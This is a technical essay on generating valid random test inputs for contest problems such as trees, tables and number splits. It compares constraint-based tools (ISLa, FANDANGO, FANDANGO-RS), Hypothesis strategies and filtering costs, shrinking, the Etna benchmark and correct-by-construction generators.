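For the tree problem, the grammar needs separate symbols for edges and queries, so that a constraint can refer to one without the other:

```
<input> ::= <n> <q> ⏎ <letters> ⏎ <edges><queries>
<edges> ::= (nothing) | <edge><edges>
<edge>  ::= <u> <v> ⏎
```

Most of the specification is now easy to add. The number of `<letter>` nodes must equal n, the number of `<edge>` nodes must equal n − 1, and every `<u>` and `<v>` must lie between 1 and n.

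The tree condition is harder. A version that only compares edges with each other looks like this:

```
for every <edge> e:                  e.u < e.v
for every two different <edge>s e, f:  e.v ≠ f.v
```

The n − 1 larger ends are then distinct numbers from 2 to n, so every vertex except 1 is the larger end of exactly one edge. Following these edges to smaller and smaller numbers leads from any vertex to vertex 1. The graph is therefore connected, and a connected graph with n vertices and n − 1 edges is a tree.

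This constraint never allows an invalid input, but it excludes many valid ones. For example, it excludes the tree with edges 1–3 and 2–3 because 3 is the larger end of both. With ten vertices, the constraint allows 362,880 of the 100 million possible trees, the same ones that the simple generator from the first section can produce.

An exact version has to look at the whole list of edges, which is easy in a programming language. This Python function counts the connected components, the separate pieces into which the graph falls:

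```
def components(n, edges):
    group = list(range(n + 1))
    count = n
    for u, v in edges:
        while group[u] != u: u = group[u]
        while group[v] != v: v = group[v]
        if u != v:
            group[u] = v
            count -= 1
    return count
```

The function merges groups of vertices as the validator in the first section does. A graph with n − 1 edges is a tree exactly when `components(n, edges) == 1`. For the invalid five-vertex input with the ring, the function returns 2 because vertex 5 is not connected to the others.

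The condition takes about ten lines to state and check. Producing an input that satisfies it is a separate problem, which existing tools approach in two very different ways.

### ISLa and the logic solver

*Input Invariants* (Steinhöfel and Zeller, 2022) introduced ISLa, the Input Specification Language, which is both a notation for constraints on grammars and a program that generates inputs from them. The program does much of this with Z3, a solver for logical formulas about numbers, strings and other data. Given a formula, Z3 searches for values that make it true or tries to prove that none exist.

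The upper limit on vertex numbers can serve as an example. In ISLa, the constraint on the first end of an edge is `str.to.int(<u>) <= str.to.int(<n>)`, and it applies to every `<u>` in the input. ISLa keeps a queue of partly expanded derivation trees, each with the constraints that it still has to satisfy. At the start there is only one tree, which consists of the symbol `<input>`. After some expansions, the queue may contain this:

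```
<n> <q> ⏎ <letters> ⏎ <u> <v> ⏎ <u> <v> ⏎ <queries>
```

Two `<u>` nodes have appeared, so ISLa adds one formula for each, u₁ ≤ n and u₂ ≤ n. The list of edges is complete and no further `<u>` can appear, so ISLa drops the general constraint and keeps the two formulas. It sends them to Z3 with a regular expression for numbers, which it derives from the grammar. Without the regular expression, Z3 could return text that the grammar doesn't allow. In Steinhöfel and Zeller's example, the solver might return three spaces for an identifier that must have three characters.

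Suppose Z3 returns n = 3, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2. ISLa parses these values into small derivation trees, which replace the open symbols. If no constraint applies to the letters and queries, an ordinary grammar-based generator fills them in at random.

A symbol usually has several alternatives, so the queue soon holds many partial trees. ISLa takes the tree with the lowest estimated score first. The score combines the effort of completing the tree, the difficulty of its constraints, its depth in the search and two measures of k-path coverage.

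Some constraints require that something exists. In XML, for instance, the name `ns1:tag` is valid only if its element or an enclosing element declares the prefix `ns1`. If no declaration exists, ISLa inserts one by wrapping an existing element in a new element that has the declaration. This can break a constraint that ISLa has already satisfied, so ISLa puts the original constraint back on the list of constraints to satisfy.

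### Conditions that need their own code

The table constraint was too hard for this method. A regular expression can describe a row with a known number of fields, but Steinhöfel (2022) reports in *Electronic Appendix to "Input Invariants"* that with quoted fields and a wide range of characters, these expressions exceeded what current solvers could handle. ISLa therefore has a special predicate, `count`, with its own Python code. It counts how often a symbol occurs in part of the tree and, if there are too few, adds more where possible. The table specification uses `count` to give the header and every row the same number of fields, from 3 to 5.

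ISLa's users can write more predicates of this kind, for example to compute the checksum in an archive file. Unlike with ordinary formulas, the order of these predicates matters. A checksum predicate has to come after all predicates that change the data it covers.

A tree predicate would work the same way, but the tester would have to write Python code that builds a tree or repairs a broken edge list. That code would be most of the generator the constraint was meant to replace.

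Steinhöfel and Zeller tested ISLa on XML, a subset of C, a text markup language, table files and archives. They report that a few lines of constraints were enough to make 100% of the generated inputs valid. Without constraints, the XML grammar produced many invalid files, about 52% of them because an opening and a closing tag didn't match.

Valid inputs can still lack variety. According to Steinhöfel, ISLa usually misses some valid inputs because it considers only a limited number of solver answers and insertions. The inputs it does generate can also be unevenly distributed. When The Fuzzing Book asks ISLa for ten configuration files with a page size of at least six digits, nine of them have the page size 989235516706537 and differ only in the buffer size. ISLa's documentation recommends requesting two answers per solver query instead of the default ten, to get more variety among the first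 results.

### The MLIR study

Programs in most languages must define a variable before they use it. For a toy language of assignments, ISLa can express this rule in a few lines by requiring that every assignment that reads a variable come after one that sets it. The sample outputs on ISLa's package page include `p := 2 ; o := 2 ; l := p`, which satisfies the rule. Three of the ten samples satisfy it by never reading a variable.

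Limpanukorn, Wang and colleagues tried a similar constraint on a real language in *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (2024). MLIR is a framework for building compilers in which each project defines its own operations. The first author wrote a grammar for 25 operations on machine-learning models and three constraints: variables must be defined before they are used, no variable may be defined twice, and types must match under simplified rules.

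ISLa frequently stalled when asked for more than ten inputs, so the team restarted it after every ten. It then produced about one input every three seconds over four hours. Every input consisted of a single operation that does nothing. When the team removed that operation from the grammar, ISLa stalled indefinitely. Without the constraints, it generated the other 24 operations, but the compiler rejected every input for violating the conditions the constraints had expressed.

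Writing the grammar and constraints took at least five hours, and debugging them took several more days. The work required detailed knowledge of both the compiler's operations and ISLa's language. The four compiler projects in the study define 1,493 operations in total.

The case study's team compared ISLa with its own tool, and ISLa's developers might have found a formulation that works. Still, the study shows that a constraint's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to satisfy. The definition-before-use condition is as easy to state for MLIR as for the toy language, but MLIR operations also need fixed numbers of arguments and matching types, and a partial program can be continued in many more ways than in the toy language.

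### FANDANGO and evolutionary search

In 2025, Zamudio Amaya, Smytzek and Zeller presented FANDANGO, which replaces the logic solver with a search. A constraint can be any Python condition, including one that calls `components`. FANDANGO doesn't have to analyze the condition's code, because it only runs the condition on complete inputs.

FANDANGO starts with a population of random inputs generated from the grammar and scores each by how well it satisfies the constraints. It keeps the best inputs unchanged, applies mutation and crossover to the population to produce new candidates, and fills the remaining places with the best of these. It repeats this process until all inputs satisfy the constraints or the search reaches a limit.

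Mutation and crossover both work on derivation trees, so every candidate stays well-formed. Mutation picks a node and regenerates everything below it. Crossover swaps subtrees with the same root symbol between two inputs. In a table file, mutation might replace a row of two fields with a row of three, and crossover might swap a row with one from another table.

The abstract of the 2025 paper, reprinted in Fandango's documentation, reports that FANDANGO is one to three orders of magnitude faster than ISLa without a loss of precision. Two later summaries report the same speedup but differ on validity. *Search-Based Generation of Complex Inputs with FANDANGO* (2026) reports 100% validity and equal or higher grammar coverage, while *Constraint-Driven Fuzzing at Scale with FANDANGO* (2026) calls validity "near-perfect". Zeller co-authored both ISLa and FANDANGO, so the comparison isn't independent,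 though it doesn't come from a rival group.

A solver can sometimes prove that no solution exists, whereas an evolutionary search that finds nothing can't rule one out. For example, a specification that mistakenly asks for a tree with n vertices and n edges has no solution. ISLa's command-line tool has a mode that checks for such contradictions.

### Why the search finds trivial inputs

When every row must have the same number of fields, FANDANGO produces only tables with one row or one column. A single row always meets this constraint, and multiple rows are most likely to meet it by chance when each has one field.

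To see how strong this effect is, suppose the generator flips a coin after every field and every row to decide whether to add another. A row then has k fields with probability 1/2^k, and ten rows all have k fields with probability 1/2^(10k). Among ten-row tables that satisfy the constraint, 1,023 out of 1,024 have a single column. Across tables of all lengths, 96% of the valid ones have only one row or one column. Rejection sampling would have the same bias, so evolution is only part of the cause. But evolution doesn't correct the bias, because a large valid table scores no better than a tiny one.

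In the tree problem, the trivial solution is n = 1, which is a good edge case, but a set of tests needs other cases too.

Testers can add constraints on size or require useful features, such as a tree whose longest path contains at least half the vertices. The slow solution would be more likely to time out on such a tree. But each added condition makes the search harder. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* reports that Fandango took more than ten seconds to generate one valid table with exactly three rows and three columns. Fandango's documentation still lists "high diversity inputs" among the features planned for 2026.

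### FANDANGO-RS

The same paper introduces FANDANGO-RS, a new version written in Rust. It translates every symbol of the grammar into a Rust type, so any value of the type for `<file>` is a well-formed file. Because the whole structure is known at compile time, the compiler can produce specialised code for traversing and changing the input.

On four formats, the team's operations for generating, checking and mutating inputs were three to four orders of magnitude faster than those of FANDANGO 1.0.0. For table files, generation took about 8 nanoseconds per node of the derivation tree, compared with 28.6 microseconds in FANDANGO. A control version in Rust that kept the grammar as data took about 80 nanoseconds. Most of this gain therefore came from leaving Python and its way of storing trees, and translating the grammar into types made generation about ten times faster again.

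The second change is to the score. FANDANGO adds up the scores for all constraints. Suppose a short, valid program has one statement but should have five, and a mutation adds a statement that reads an undefined variable. If the size score rises by 0.2 and the validity score falls by 0.3, the total falls and the search is likely to discard the longer program, even though one more mutation could have added the missing definition.

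FANDANGO-RS can treat each constraint as a separate goal, using the established algorithm NSGA-II. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. In the example, the longer program is better on size and the shorter one is better on validity, so neither dominates the other. NSGA-II first keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on until the next population is full.

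The team tested both methods on a subset of C without conditional statements, arrays or pointers. The validity constraints included definition before use, no duplicate definitions and correct types. Size constraints required at least five statements and allowed at most one function definition and one structure definition. The team used the C compiler gcc to check whether the programs were valid. Each run lasted about a minute, including the time for gcc. The table gives the number of valid programs out of all programs generated, averaged over five runs.

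| Constraints | FANDANGO | FANDANGO-RS, one score | FANDANGO-RS, separate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, grammar only | 1,493 of 3,100 | 656 of 5,600 | same method |
| Validity | 540 of 540 | 2,145 of 2,145 | 2,142 of 2,143 |
| Validity and size | none | 0 of 584 | 877 of 939 |

Both scoring methods work equally well with only the validity constraints, because the search can satisfy them all with programs of one or two statements. When programs must also be large, the single score produces no valid programs, even in the faster Rust version. The separate goals satisfied constraints including definition before use, on which ISLa stalled in the MLIR study, but the C subset and the MLIR operations are too different for a direct comparison.

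Without constraints (first row), FANDANGO-RS generated 5,600 programs in 0.02 seconds, and gcc took the rest of the minute to check them. This yielded 656 valid programs, not far below the 877 in the last row, but with no control over their size. The programs generated without constraints even had slightly higher k-path coverage, 72.62% compared with 68.87% for k = 5. The larger programs still tend to satisfy constraints in trivial ways, for instance by defining variables that no later statement uses.

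Scores that measure the distance from validity can also guide the generation of almost valid inputs. The team used FANDANGO-RS to generate almost correct programs and gave them to gcc and to a C compiler written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The model-written compiler accepted programs that defined the same variable twice in one scope and programs that gave global variables non-constant initial values. Almost valid inputs, such as a graph with n − 1 edges and two components, could test a programming contest's validator in the same way.

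### Giving the search something to climb

According to *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs*, an evolutionary search works best when a candidate's score reflects its distance from a solution or when crossover can supply a missing part. Otherwise, finding a solution depends on luck.

A tree constraint that only returns true or false can't guide the search in this way. The five-vertex graph containing a ring needs one changed edge to become a tree, while the graph with four copies of the edge 1–2 needs three, but both get the same score. If the constraint is written as `components(n, edges) == 1`, the search can use the difference between the number of components and 1 as the distance. The graph with the ring has two components and the one with the copied edge has four, so the graph with the ring scores better.

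Crossover helps little here because combining half of one tree's edges with half of another's rarely produces a tree. If the two parts have different lengths, the number of edges is also wrong. The search therefore has to rely mainly on mutations that replace one edge at a time.

With 100 vertices, 99 random edges almost never form a tree, so an unguided search is hopeless. A search guided by the component count can start from a random set of 99 edges, which typically leaves about 18 components, and reduce this number step by step. The last step is often the hardest. Suppose one vertex is still isolated and the rest of the graph contains a single cycle of ten edges. A successful mutation has to remove one of these ten edges and connect the isolated vertex to the rest. This happens about once in 500 attempts, which a computer can make quickly.

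For 100,000 vertices, the same last step succeeds about once in 500 million attempts. Each candidate is also slow to generate, because a file with 100,000 letters, edges and queries has well over a million nodes. If the speeds for table files held at this size, FANDANGO would need about half a minute or more to generate one candidate, and FANDANGO-RS about a hundredth of a second. Even FANDANGO-RS would take months to find the last edge if it generated every candidate from scratch. If it changed single edges in place instead, it would still have to check hundreds of millions of candidates.

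FANDANGO-RS lets testers supply their own generator for any symbol in the grammar. They can use the simple tree generator for `<edges>` and leave the rest of the file to the grammar and the remaining constraints. Generating the edges then takes a single pass over the vertices, but the tests contain only trees that the supplied generator can produce.

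## Generators in property-based testing libraries

In property-based testing, a tester writes a property, which is a condition that a program should satisfy on every valid input, and a library checks it on hundreds or thousands of random inputs. FANDANGO-RS accepts hand-written generators for single symbols of a grammar, but these libraries don't use a grammar, and the tester writes the whole input generator in a programming language by combining small generators from the library.

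Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced QuickCheck, a Haskell library, in a 2000 paper. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) credits it with making property-based testing popular and mentions successors in more than half a dozen languages. Hypothesis, the Python successor, calls its generators "strategies". *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 500,000 Hypothesis users in 2021.

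For the tree problem, the natural property is that a submission prints the same answers as the slow solution, which is always right and fast enough on small inputs:

```
@given(inputs())
def test_submission(x):
    assert submission(x) == slow_solution(x)
```

Comparison with a second implementation was by far the most common kind of property among the developers Goldstein and colleagues interviewed (17 of 30). The remaining step is to write `inputs`.

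### The building blocks

Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference* lists the available parts and how each one shrinks, that is, how the library simplifies a value after it has made a test fail. These parts matter most for contest inputs:

| Strategy | What it generates | Direction of shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| `integers(a, b)` | an integer from a to b | towards zero |
| `text(alphabet, min_size, max_size)` | a string over the given characters | towards shorter strings |
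| `lists(elements, min_size, max_size, unique)` | a list, on request without repeats | fewer elements, then simpler ones |
| `tuples(s, t)` | a pair with one value from each strategy | each part separately |
| `one_of(s, t)` | a value from either strategy | towards the strategy named first |
| `permutations(values)` | the values in some order | towards the original order |

The last row provides in one call what a context-free grammar can express only at exponential size.

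Testers can adapt any strategy in two ways. `s.map(f)` applies the function f to every value, so `lists(integers()).map(sorted)` generates sorted lists. `s.filter(f)` keeps only the values for which f returns true, which is rejection sampling. Mapping before filtering can discard fewer values than filtering alone. Suppose a graph edge should list its smaller vertex first. With 20 vertices, filtering random pairs for u < v discards 52.5% of them. Sorting each pair and then filtering out pairs of equal vertices discards only 5%. An old edition of the Hypothesis documentation recommends this combination for pairs of integers, and advises testers to use filters to remove corner cases rather than large parts of the search space.

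One part of an input often depends on another, as when the length of a string depends on n. Hypothesis handles this with `composite`, which turns a function into a strategy. The function receives a helper, `draw`, that returns an actual value from any strategy, and later draws can use that value. A counter in a CCFG also lets an earlier value set the number of repetitions, but a `composite` function can use the earlier value in any computation.

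### The tree problem as a strategy

The following strategy covers the whole input specification, except that it limits n and q to 20. It uses the function `components` from the previous section.

```
@composite
def inputs(draw):
    n = draw(integers(1, 20))
    q = draw(integers(1, 20))
    letters = draw(text("abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz",
                        min_size=n, max_size=n))
    pair = tuples(integers(1, n), integers(1, n))
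    queries = draw(lists(pair, min_size=q, max_size=q))

    edge = pair.filter(lambda e: e[0] != e[1])
    edge_list = lists(edge, min_size=n-1, max_size=n-1,
                      unique_by=frozenset)
    edges = draw(edge_list.filter(
                 lambda es: components(n, es) == 1))
    return n, q, letters, edges, queries
```

Dependent draws produce valid numbers, a valid string and valid queries, so no candidate fails because of them. For the edges, `unique_by=frozenset` makes the library treat `1 2` and `2 1` as the same edge, so the list has n − 1 different edges. The final filter keeps the list only if the graph is connected.

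Within the limits on n and q, this strategy can generate every valid input, including every tree with its edges in any order and either endpoint first. Unlike the simple generator from the first section, it can therefore expose a program that expects each edge to list the parent first.

Filtering also makes all trees with n vertices equally likely if every set of n − 1 edges is equally likely before the filter. With ten vertices, 1.8% of the accepted trees are then lines, compared with 0.07% from the simple generator.

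### What the filter costs

By Cayley's formula, there are n^(n−2) trees on n numbered vertices. A graph on these vertices has n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, and the candidate is a random choice of n − 1 of them. The probability that it is a tree is therefore

p(n) = n^(n−2) / C(n(n − 1)/2, n − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n = 10, there are 45 possible edges and 886,163,135 ways to choose nine of them. Exactly 100,000,000 of these choices are trees, or 11.3%. (Independently drawn endpoints, as in the counter grammar, gave under 2%, because they also produce repeated edges and edges from a vertex to itself.)

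The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the process starts again. The expected number of attempts E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

| Vertices | Probability of a tree | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 11% | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.41% | 245 |
| 30 | 0.016% | about 6,200 |
| 50 | 0.000027% | about 3.6 million |
| 100 | 4 in 10^14 | about 2 × 10^13 |

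For large n, p(n) is close to e · √(2π/n) · (2/e)^(n−1), so each additional vertex lowers the probability by a little more than a quarter. A computer that checks a million candidates per second would need about nine months to find one tree with 100 vertices, and the specification allows trees with 100,000.

In the strategy above, n is random too, which hides the problem. Candidates with few vertices pass the filter easily, while those with many almost never do. Suppose n is uniform between 1 and 20 and the generator draws a new n after every failure. The sum of p(1) to p(20) is about 5.9, so the share of accepted inputs with n vertices is p(n)/5.9. Since p(1), p(2) and p(3) are all 1, half of the accepted inputs have at most three vertices, and three quarters have at most five. Fewer than 5% have more than ten, and only about one in 1,400 has 20.

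Raising the upper limit on n barely changes this. When n is drawn uniformly from the specification's range of 1 to 100,000, only about one candidate in 17,000 passes, and three quarters of the accepted inputs still have at most five vertices. The generator can now produce every valid input, including the long line, but in practice the tests are all tiny.

A generator could avoid the skew by holding n fixed and redrawing only the edges until they form a tree. It would then have to do the full amount of work shown in the table for each large n.

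### Filters, assumptions and early returns

As a compromise, when a value fails a filter, Hypothesis tries a few more times within the same test case, and if those tries fail too, it abandons the test case and starts another. Three tries would raise the chance of success from 11% to 30% at n = 10, and from 0.4% to 1.2% at n = 20, so the accepted inputs would still be mostly small. According to Hypothesis' *Adapting strategies*, the library can often rewrite simple filters so that it generates suitable values directly. It can do this for a condition such as "at least 5", but not for a filter that runs a graph algorithm, which it cannot analyze.

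The alternative is `assume`, a call inside the test that discards the whole test case when a condition is false. Testers need it when a condition involves several values from separate strategies. It is less efficient because Hypothesis has to generate a whole new test case after each failure. Neither kind of discarded case counts towards the target number of inputs, which is 100 by default, so if a test assumes that a random integer is even, Hypothesis runs it about 200 times.

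If a test skips unwanted inputs with a plain `return`, the library counts those test cases as passed rather than discarded. With n = 20 and 100 test cases, a test that returns early whenever the edges don't form a tree would check 0.4 trees on average. In two runs out of three, it would pass without checking any.

Hypothesis' *Health checks* describes warnings for strategies that are slow, discard too many inputs or branch too often. The message for excessive filtering includes the counts, for instance 8 inputs generated and 50 filtered out, and a caution that so much filtering may distort the distribution. A strategy for trees with exactly 20 vertices would certainly trigger this warning. If n is instead uniform from 1 to 20, about 30% of the candidates pass even without retries, roughly twice the rate in that message. This strategy could well not trigger the warning, even though half of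 its inputs have three vertices or fewer.

In a talk, Pierce (2022) states on a slide that rejection sampling "doesn't work!" for properties with preconditions. His example is a function on directed acyclic graphs, for which he uses a dedicated generator instead. The calculation above supports his claim for all but small trees, but the claim is too strong for conditions that a fair share of random values satisfy.

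### Who chooses the distribution

QuickCheck lets testers set a size for the generated values and attach weights to the alternatives, but Hypothesis deliberately offers neither control. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* explains that testers decide which inputs are possible (the domain, or support) and the library decides how likely each one is. Its main argument is that people choose distributions badly, concentrating on the bugs they already suspect and neglecting the rest. A distribution that suits one property may also be wrong for another.

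Hypothesis's built-in distribution is neither uniform nor realistic. `integers` picks the ends of its range more often than other values, which helps find mistakes at n = 1 or n = 20. The library also replays earlier inputs with one part copied over another, because some bugs appear only when two fields have the same value, and it collects constants from the source code under test. The percentages in the last two subsections assume uniform choices, so they are only a guide to what Hypothesis would do. Still, no weighting of individual vertex numbers would make a random set of edges with 100 vertices likely to be a tree.

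This division of labour is awkward for contest problems. Testers are advised to use the most general strategy they can, since any restriction may exclude the input that reveals a bug. The filtered strategy follows this advice exactly. But a problem setter knows that slow solutions fail on long paths, so they want many such inputs. In Hypothesis, the setter has to specify this through the domain, for example with `one_of` and a separate strategy for lines.

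Input size is the other obstacle, because Hypothesis limits the number of random choices behind a test case and discards test cases that exceed the limit. Its documentation doesn't give the limit, but a full-size input for the tree problem needs about 500,000 choices, one for each letter and one for each end of every edge and query. The reference's section on arrays describes the library as "primarily designed around testing small examples" and treats a few hundred elements as large.

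A tester can get around the limit by drawing only n and a seed and having an ordinary random number generator build the tree. This loses the benefit of the library's shrinking, because the library would try smaller seeds, and a smaller seed does not generally produce a simpler tree.

### Shrinking without breaking the tree

Randomly generated inputs that fail a test can be hard to read, so some libraries simplify them, a process called shrinking. *Some stuff on example simplification in Hypothesis* (MacIver, 2015) gives the example of a test that fails on the list [1, 2, 3]. Hypothesis probably first found a list of about 20 elements with numbers like 349781419708474 and then simplified it. QuickCheck had shrinking long before Hypothesis, though MacIver considers Hypothesis's version unusually sophisticated.

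In many libraries, the tester writes a function that proposes simpler versions of a failing value. The library runs the test on each version, keeps one that still fails, and repeats. To remove a single vertex in the tree problem, the function has to pick a vertex with only one edge, delete that edge and the vertex's letter, lower n by one, renumber all higher vertices, and redirect every query that mentions the deleted vertex. If it skips any step, the result is usually invalid.

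Invalid inputs do more harm during shrinking than during ordinary generation. The library keeps any input that still makes the test fail, and an invalid input often does so for a reason unrelated to the original bug. Suppose a submission ignores the end points of each path, and the shrinking function produces the five-vertex graph with the ring from the first section. Even two correct programs can disagree on this graph. The library would accept it as a simpler example of the failure, and the tester would look for a bug in how the program handles cycles. One developer told Goldstein and colleagues that they hated writing shrinkers, and another said it is easy to write one that accidentally breaks an invariant and so makes the test fail.

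Checking validity before each run prevents such false leads, but the library then rejects most small changes, and shrinking may get stuck at a large input.

Hypothesis shrinks the random choices behind an input instead of the input itself. It records what each `draw` returned, tries shorter or smaller choices, and runs the generator again. Goldstein and colleagues call this approach internal test-case reduction and count guaranteed validity among its advantages, since every simplified input comes from the generator and passes its filters. The guarantee covers only the conditions the generator enforces, so if the tester forgot the tree condition, shrunken inputs may violate it too.

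How well shrinking works depends on how the generator uses its choices. In the filtered strategy, lowering n from 14 to 13 leaves one edge too many and possibly edges to a vertex that no longer exists, and the edges left after a repair rarely form a tree. The simple generator constructs the tree directly. It needs no filter because any choice of earlier vertices as parents gives a tree, so every attempt at shrinking yields a valid input. Shrinking moves the parents towards 1, which brings the tree closer to a star. If a program fails only on paths with at least four edges, shrinking might end with the parents 1, 1, 2 and 3 for vertices 2 to 5. These parents give the path 4–2–1–3–5, which is a convenient input for debugging.

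### Filtering and hand-written generators in Etna

Keles and colleagues built Etna to compare generators by the bugs they find. They insert bugs by hand into correct programs, and each task pairs one bug with a property it violates. A generator solves a task if it exposes the bug in all ten trials, each limited to 60 seconds.

One of their programs handles binary search trees, in which each node's key is larger than all keys to its left and smaller than all keys to its right. The property for insertion is that inserting a key into a valid search tree gives a valid search tree. The simplest generator follows only the data type. It builds arbitrary binary trees with arbitrary keys, and the library discards any that are not search trees. A hand-written generator produces only valid search trees.

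The first experiment used four Haskell programs: search trees, red-black trees and two small programming languages with type systems. The hand-written generators solved every task. QuickCheck with generators derived from the data types solved 124 and failed on 43. Of the tasks that both solved, the hand-written generators were significantly faster on 83 and needed significantly fewer *valid* inputs on 89. So the derived generators spent time on candidates that the filter discarded, and the inputs that passed it were often worse at finding bugs. A bias towards small inputs, as with the graph trees above, may be part of the reason, although Keles and colleagues don't test this.

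Their comparison of two libraries that list inputs systematically instead of drawing them at random found that larger inputs were much less often valid. Only 1% of the first thousand binary trees from SmallCheck, which have up to ten nodes, are search trees, compared with 13% of the first thousand from LeanCheck, which have at most four. LeanCheck solved 82% of the tasks and SmallCheck 35%. LeanCheck also did better than QuickCheck's derived generators, partly because QuickCheck found some bugs in only a few of the ten trials.

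In another experiment, Keles and colleagues varied the size of valid search trees from three to 30 nodes. Small trees were enough to find most bugs, and some bugs became much harder to find as the trees grew. For example, one buggy program deletes a key only if it is at the root. The property deletes two keys in both orders and compares the results, so it fails only if one key is the root and the other becomes the root after the first deletion. Two random keys rarely meet this condition in a large tree. Many small inputs can therefore be the better choice for finding wrong answers in a contest, but exposing a slow solution still requires a large input.

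### Harder conditions and feedback

A red-black tree is a search tree with coloured nodes. No red node may have a red child, and every path from the root down to an empty position must pass the same number of black nodes. Far fewer random trees satisfy these rules. In the proof assistant Rocq, whose testing library is QuickChick, Keles and colleagues compared four kinds of generators:

| Generator | Search trees | Red-black trees: unsolved tasks |
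|---|---|---|
| From the data type, with filtering | most tasks solved within 0.1 seconds | 23 |
| Guided by feedback | the same, but a few tasks missed | 25 |
| Derived from a formal validity condition | most tasks solved within 0.1 seconds | 10 |
| Hand-written | most tasks solved within 0.1 seconds | 0 |

The feedback-guided generator mutates earlier inputs and keeps the new ones that reach new branches of the program, as fuzzing tools do. On red-black trees, it did no better than plain filtering.

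Feedback helped in the hardest case, a simulated machine that should keep secret data from influencing public results. Testing this requires two machine states that agree on everything public. Two random states almost never do, and plain filtering produced practically no valid inputs. One of the feedback-guided versions starts from two identical copies, so its first pair is always valid, and then mutates them. The feedback-guided generators found about 30 bugs in at least one of ten trials, but fewer than ten of those bugs turned up in every trial. The hand-written generator was clearly better than both feedback-guided versions.

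Default settings also had a large influence. The feedback-guided generator originally moved to large inputs too quickly and filled its pool of invalid inputs with useless ones. It improved on all the programs after the team fixed both problems. In OCaml, one library's standard list generator returns an empty list half the time and halves the size limit after every element, so it rarely produces lists of more than five elements. Another library tended to produce trees that had only one or two nodes or several thousand. The team adjusted both before the comparison.

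The hand-written generators are meant as an upper bound, and testing researchers wrote them for well-known data structures. The results show what a good generator can do, but not whether an ordinary developer would write one. Keles and colleagues note that for complicated inputs, such as well-typed programs, a good hand-written generator can be a research result.

### What developers say about writing generators

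Goldstein and colleagues interviewed developers at Jane Street, a financial firm that uses property-based testing heavily. In 17 of the 30 interviews, participants mentioned needing inputs that satisfy a precondition. Their examples range from non-empty lists, which are easy to generate at random, to harder cases like red-black trees and well-structured XML documents.

Hand-written generators came up in 19 interviews, as did generators that a tool derives from the data type. Participants liked the derived generators but resented having to write their own. Six described writing generators as tedious and seven as high-effort, and one called it the biggest annoyance in using QuickCheck. The developers wrote these tests in the middle of other programming work, so they especially disliked spending a long time on a generator. However, the firm's derivation tool can't handle complex preconditions.

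One participant's solution was to change the data type so that every value is valid. If a function accepts only the flags 0, 1 and 2, an enumerated type with three values is better than an integer, and the tool can then derive a suitable generator. Similarly, representing a tree as a list of parents makes every value valid.

The developers also had trouble with probabilities. One wanted to make some values more frequent but said his guesses at the right numbers were all "just random". Another saw a conflict between covering everything and covering realistic cases. He considered combining two generators but decided that "that way lies madness". These remarks lend some support to Hypothesis's decision not to let users control the distribution.

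Most of the participants were experienced and liked property-based testing, and nearly all used the same OCaml tools. The interviewers also do research on property-based testing. Beginners, or people preparing a contest on a short deadline, may well find generators even harder.

Few participants checked their generators systematically. Eight looked at sample inputs, seven put bugs into their own code to see whether the tests would catch them, and two measured code coverage. Eleven said they thought less about the effectiveness of their tests than they should. One remembered a bug in published code that the tests had missed because the generator never produced the case he had in mind. Goldstein and colleagues want every library to report how many inputs it discarded. The OCaml version of QuickCheck hides its output when a test succeeds, so a developer whose filter lets through only tiny trees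 sees just that the test passed.

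## Building valid numbers, strings, trees and graphs

The simple tree generator is correct by construction, meaning it can produce only valid inputs, so it needs no filter. Most structures in contest problems have such a construction. It is often only a few lines long, and its running time is usually linear in the input size or slightly worse. But two constructions for the same structure can produce very different distributions, so a wrong program may fail on nearly every input from one and on none from the other.

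### Numbers

Suppose a problem asks for 100,000 distinct numbers between 1 and 10^9. If a generator draws them independently, the probability that they all differ is e^(−5), or about 0.7%, so redrawing the whole list until it has no repeats would take about 150 attempts. A generator that stores the numbers drawn so far and redraws only repeats needs about five extra draws in total.

Redrawing becomes slow when the list uses most of the range. Producing all the numbers from 1 to 100,000 in random order takes about 1.2 million draws, more than half of them for the last thousand numbers. A shuffle avoids this. The generator lists the range in order, swaps the first entry with a random entry from the first onwards, swaps the second with a random entry from the second onwards, and stops after k swaps. The first k entries are then distinct, and every ordered choice of k numbers is equally likely.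 If the range is huge, the generator can store only the entries that have moved.

The C++ test-generation library tgen (2026) uses such a shuffle, while the older library jngen redraws. In benchmarks by tgen's developer, generating five million distinct numbers from a range of ten million took about one second with tgen and two with jngen.

Other problems require numbers with a fixed total. In Codeforces 1369C, k positive numbers must add up to n, a constraint that the counter grammar for that problem left out. A generator can satisfy it by treating n as a row of n units and cutting the row at k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps, chosen uniformly at random. With n = 10 and k = 3, cuts after units 3 and 7 give the parts 3, 4 and 3. Each split comes from exactly one set of cuts, so all C(n − 1, k − 1) splits are equally likely. If parts may be zero, the generator splits n + k in the same way and subtracts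 1 from each part.

This works only if the cut points are different. Drawing them independently is faster, but splits with repeated cuts then come up too rarely. For example, if 2 is split into three parts that may be zero, two independent cuts between 0 and 2 give 0, 1, 1 in two of nine cases but 0, 0, 2 in only one. Both libraries offer this fast version, and tgen also has a uniform one. When the parts have an upper limit, the uniform version counts the ways to complete the split after each possible next part and picks the part in proportion to that count. This takes up to n · k steps.

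A more obvious method draws the first part from everything available, the second from what is left, and so on. The split is always valid but poor. When 100,000 is split into 1,000 parts, the first dozen or so typically use up nearly all of the surplus, and almost all the others are 1.

Many problems put several cases in one file and limit the sum of n over all of them, say to 200,000. The cut-point method can split this total among the cases, but when there are many cases, they all tend to be small. With 10,000 cases, the average n is 20 and the largest is usually only about 200, so a program that takes n² steps per case would pass easily. To catch it, the setter also needs a file with a single case of size 200,000. Another file might perhaps have a large case followed by thousands of tiny ones, to catch programs that clear a full-size array before every case.

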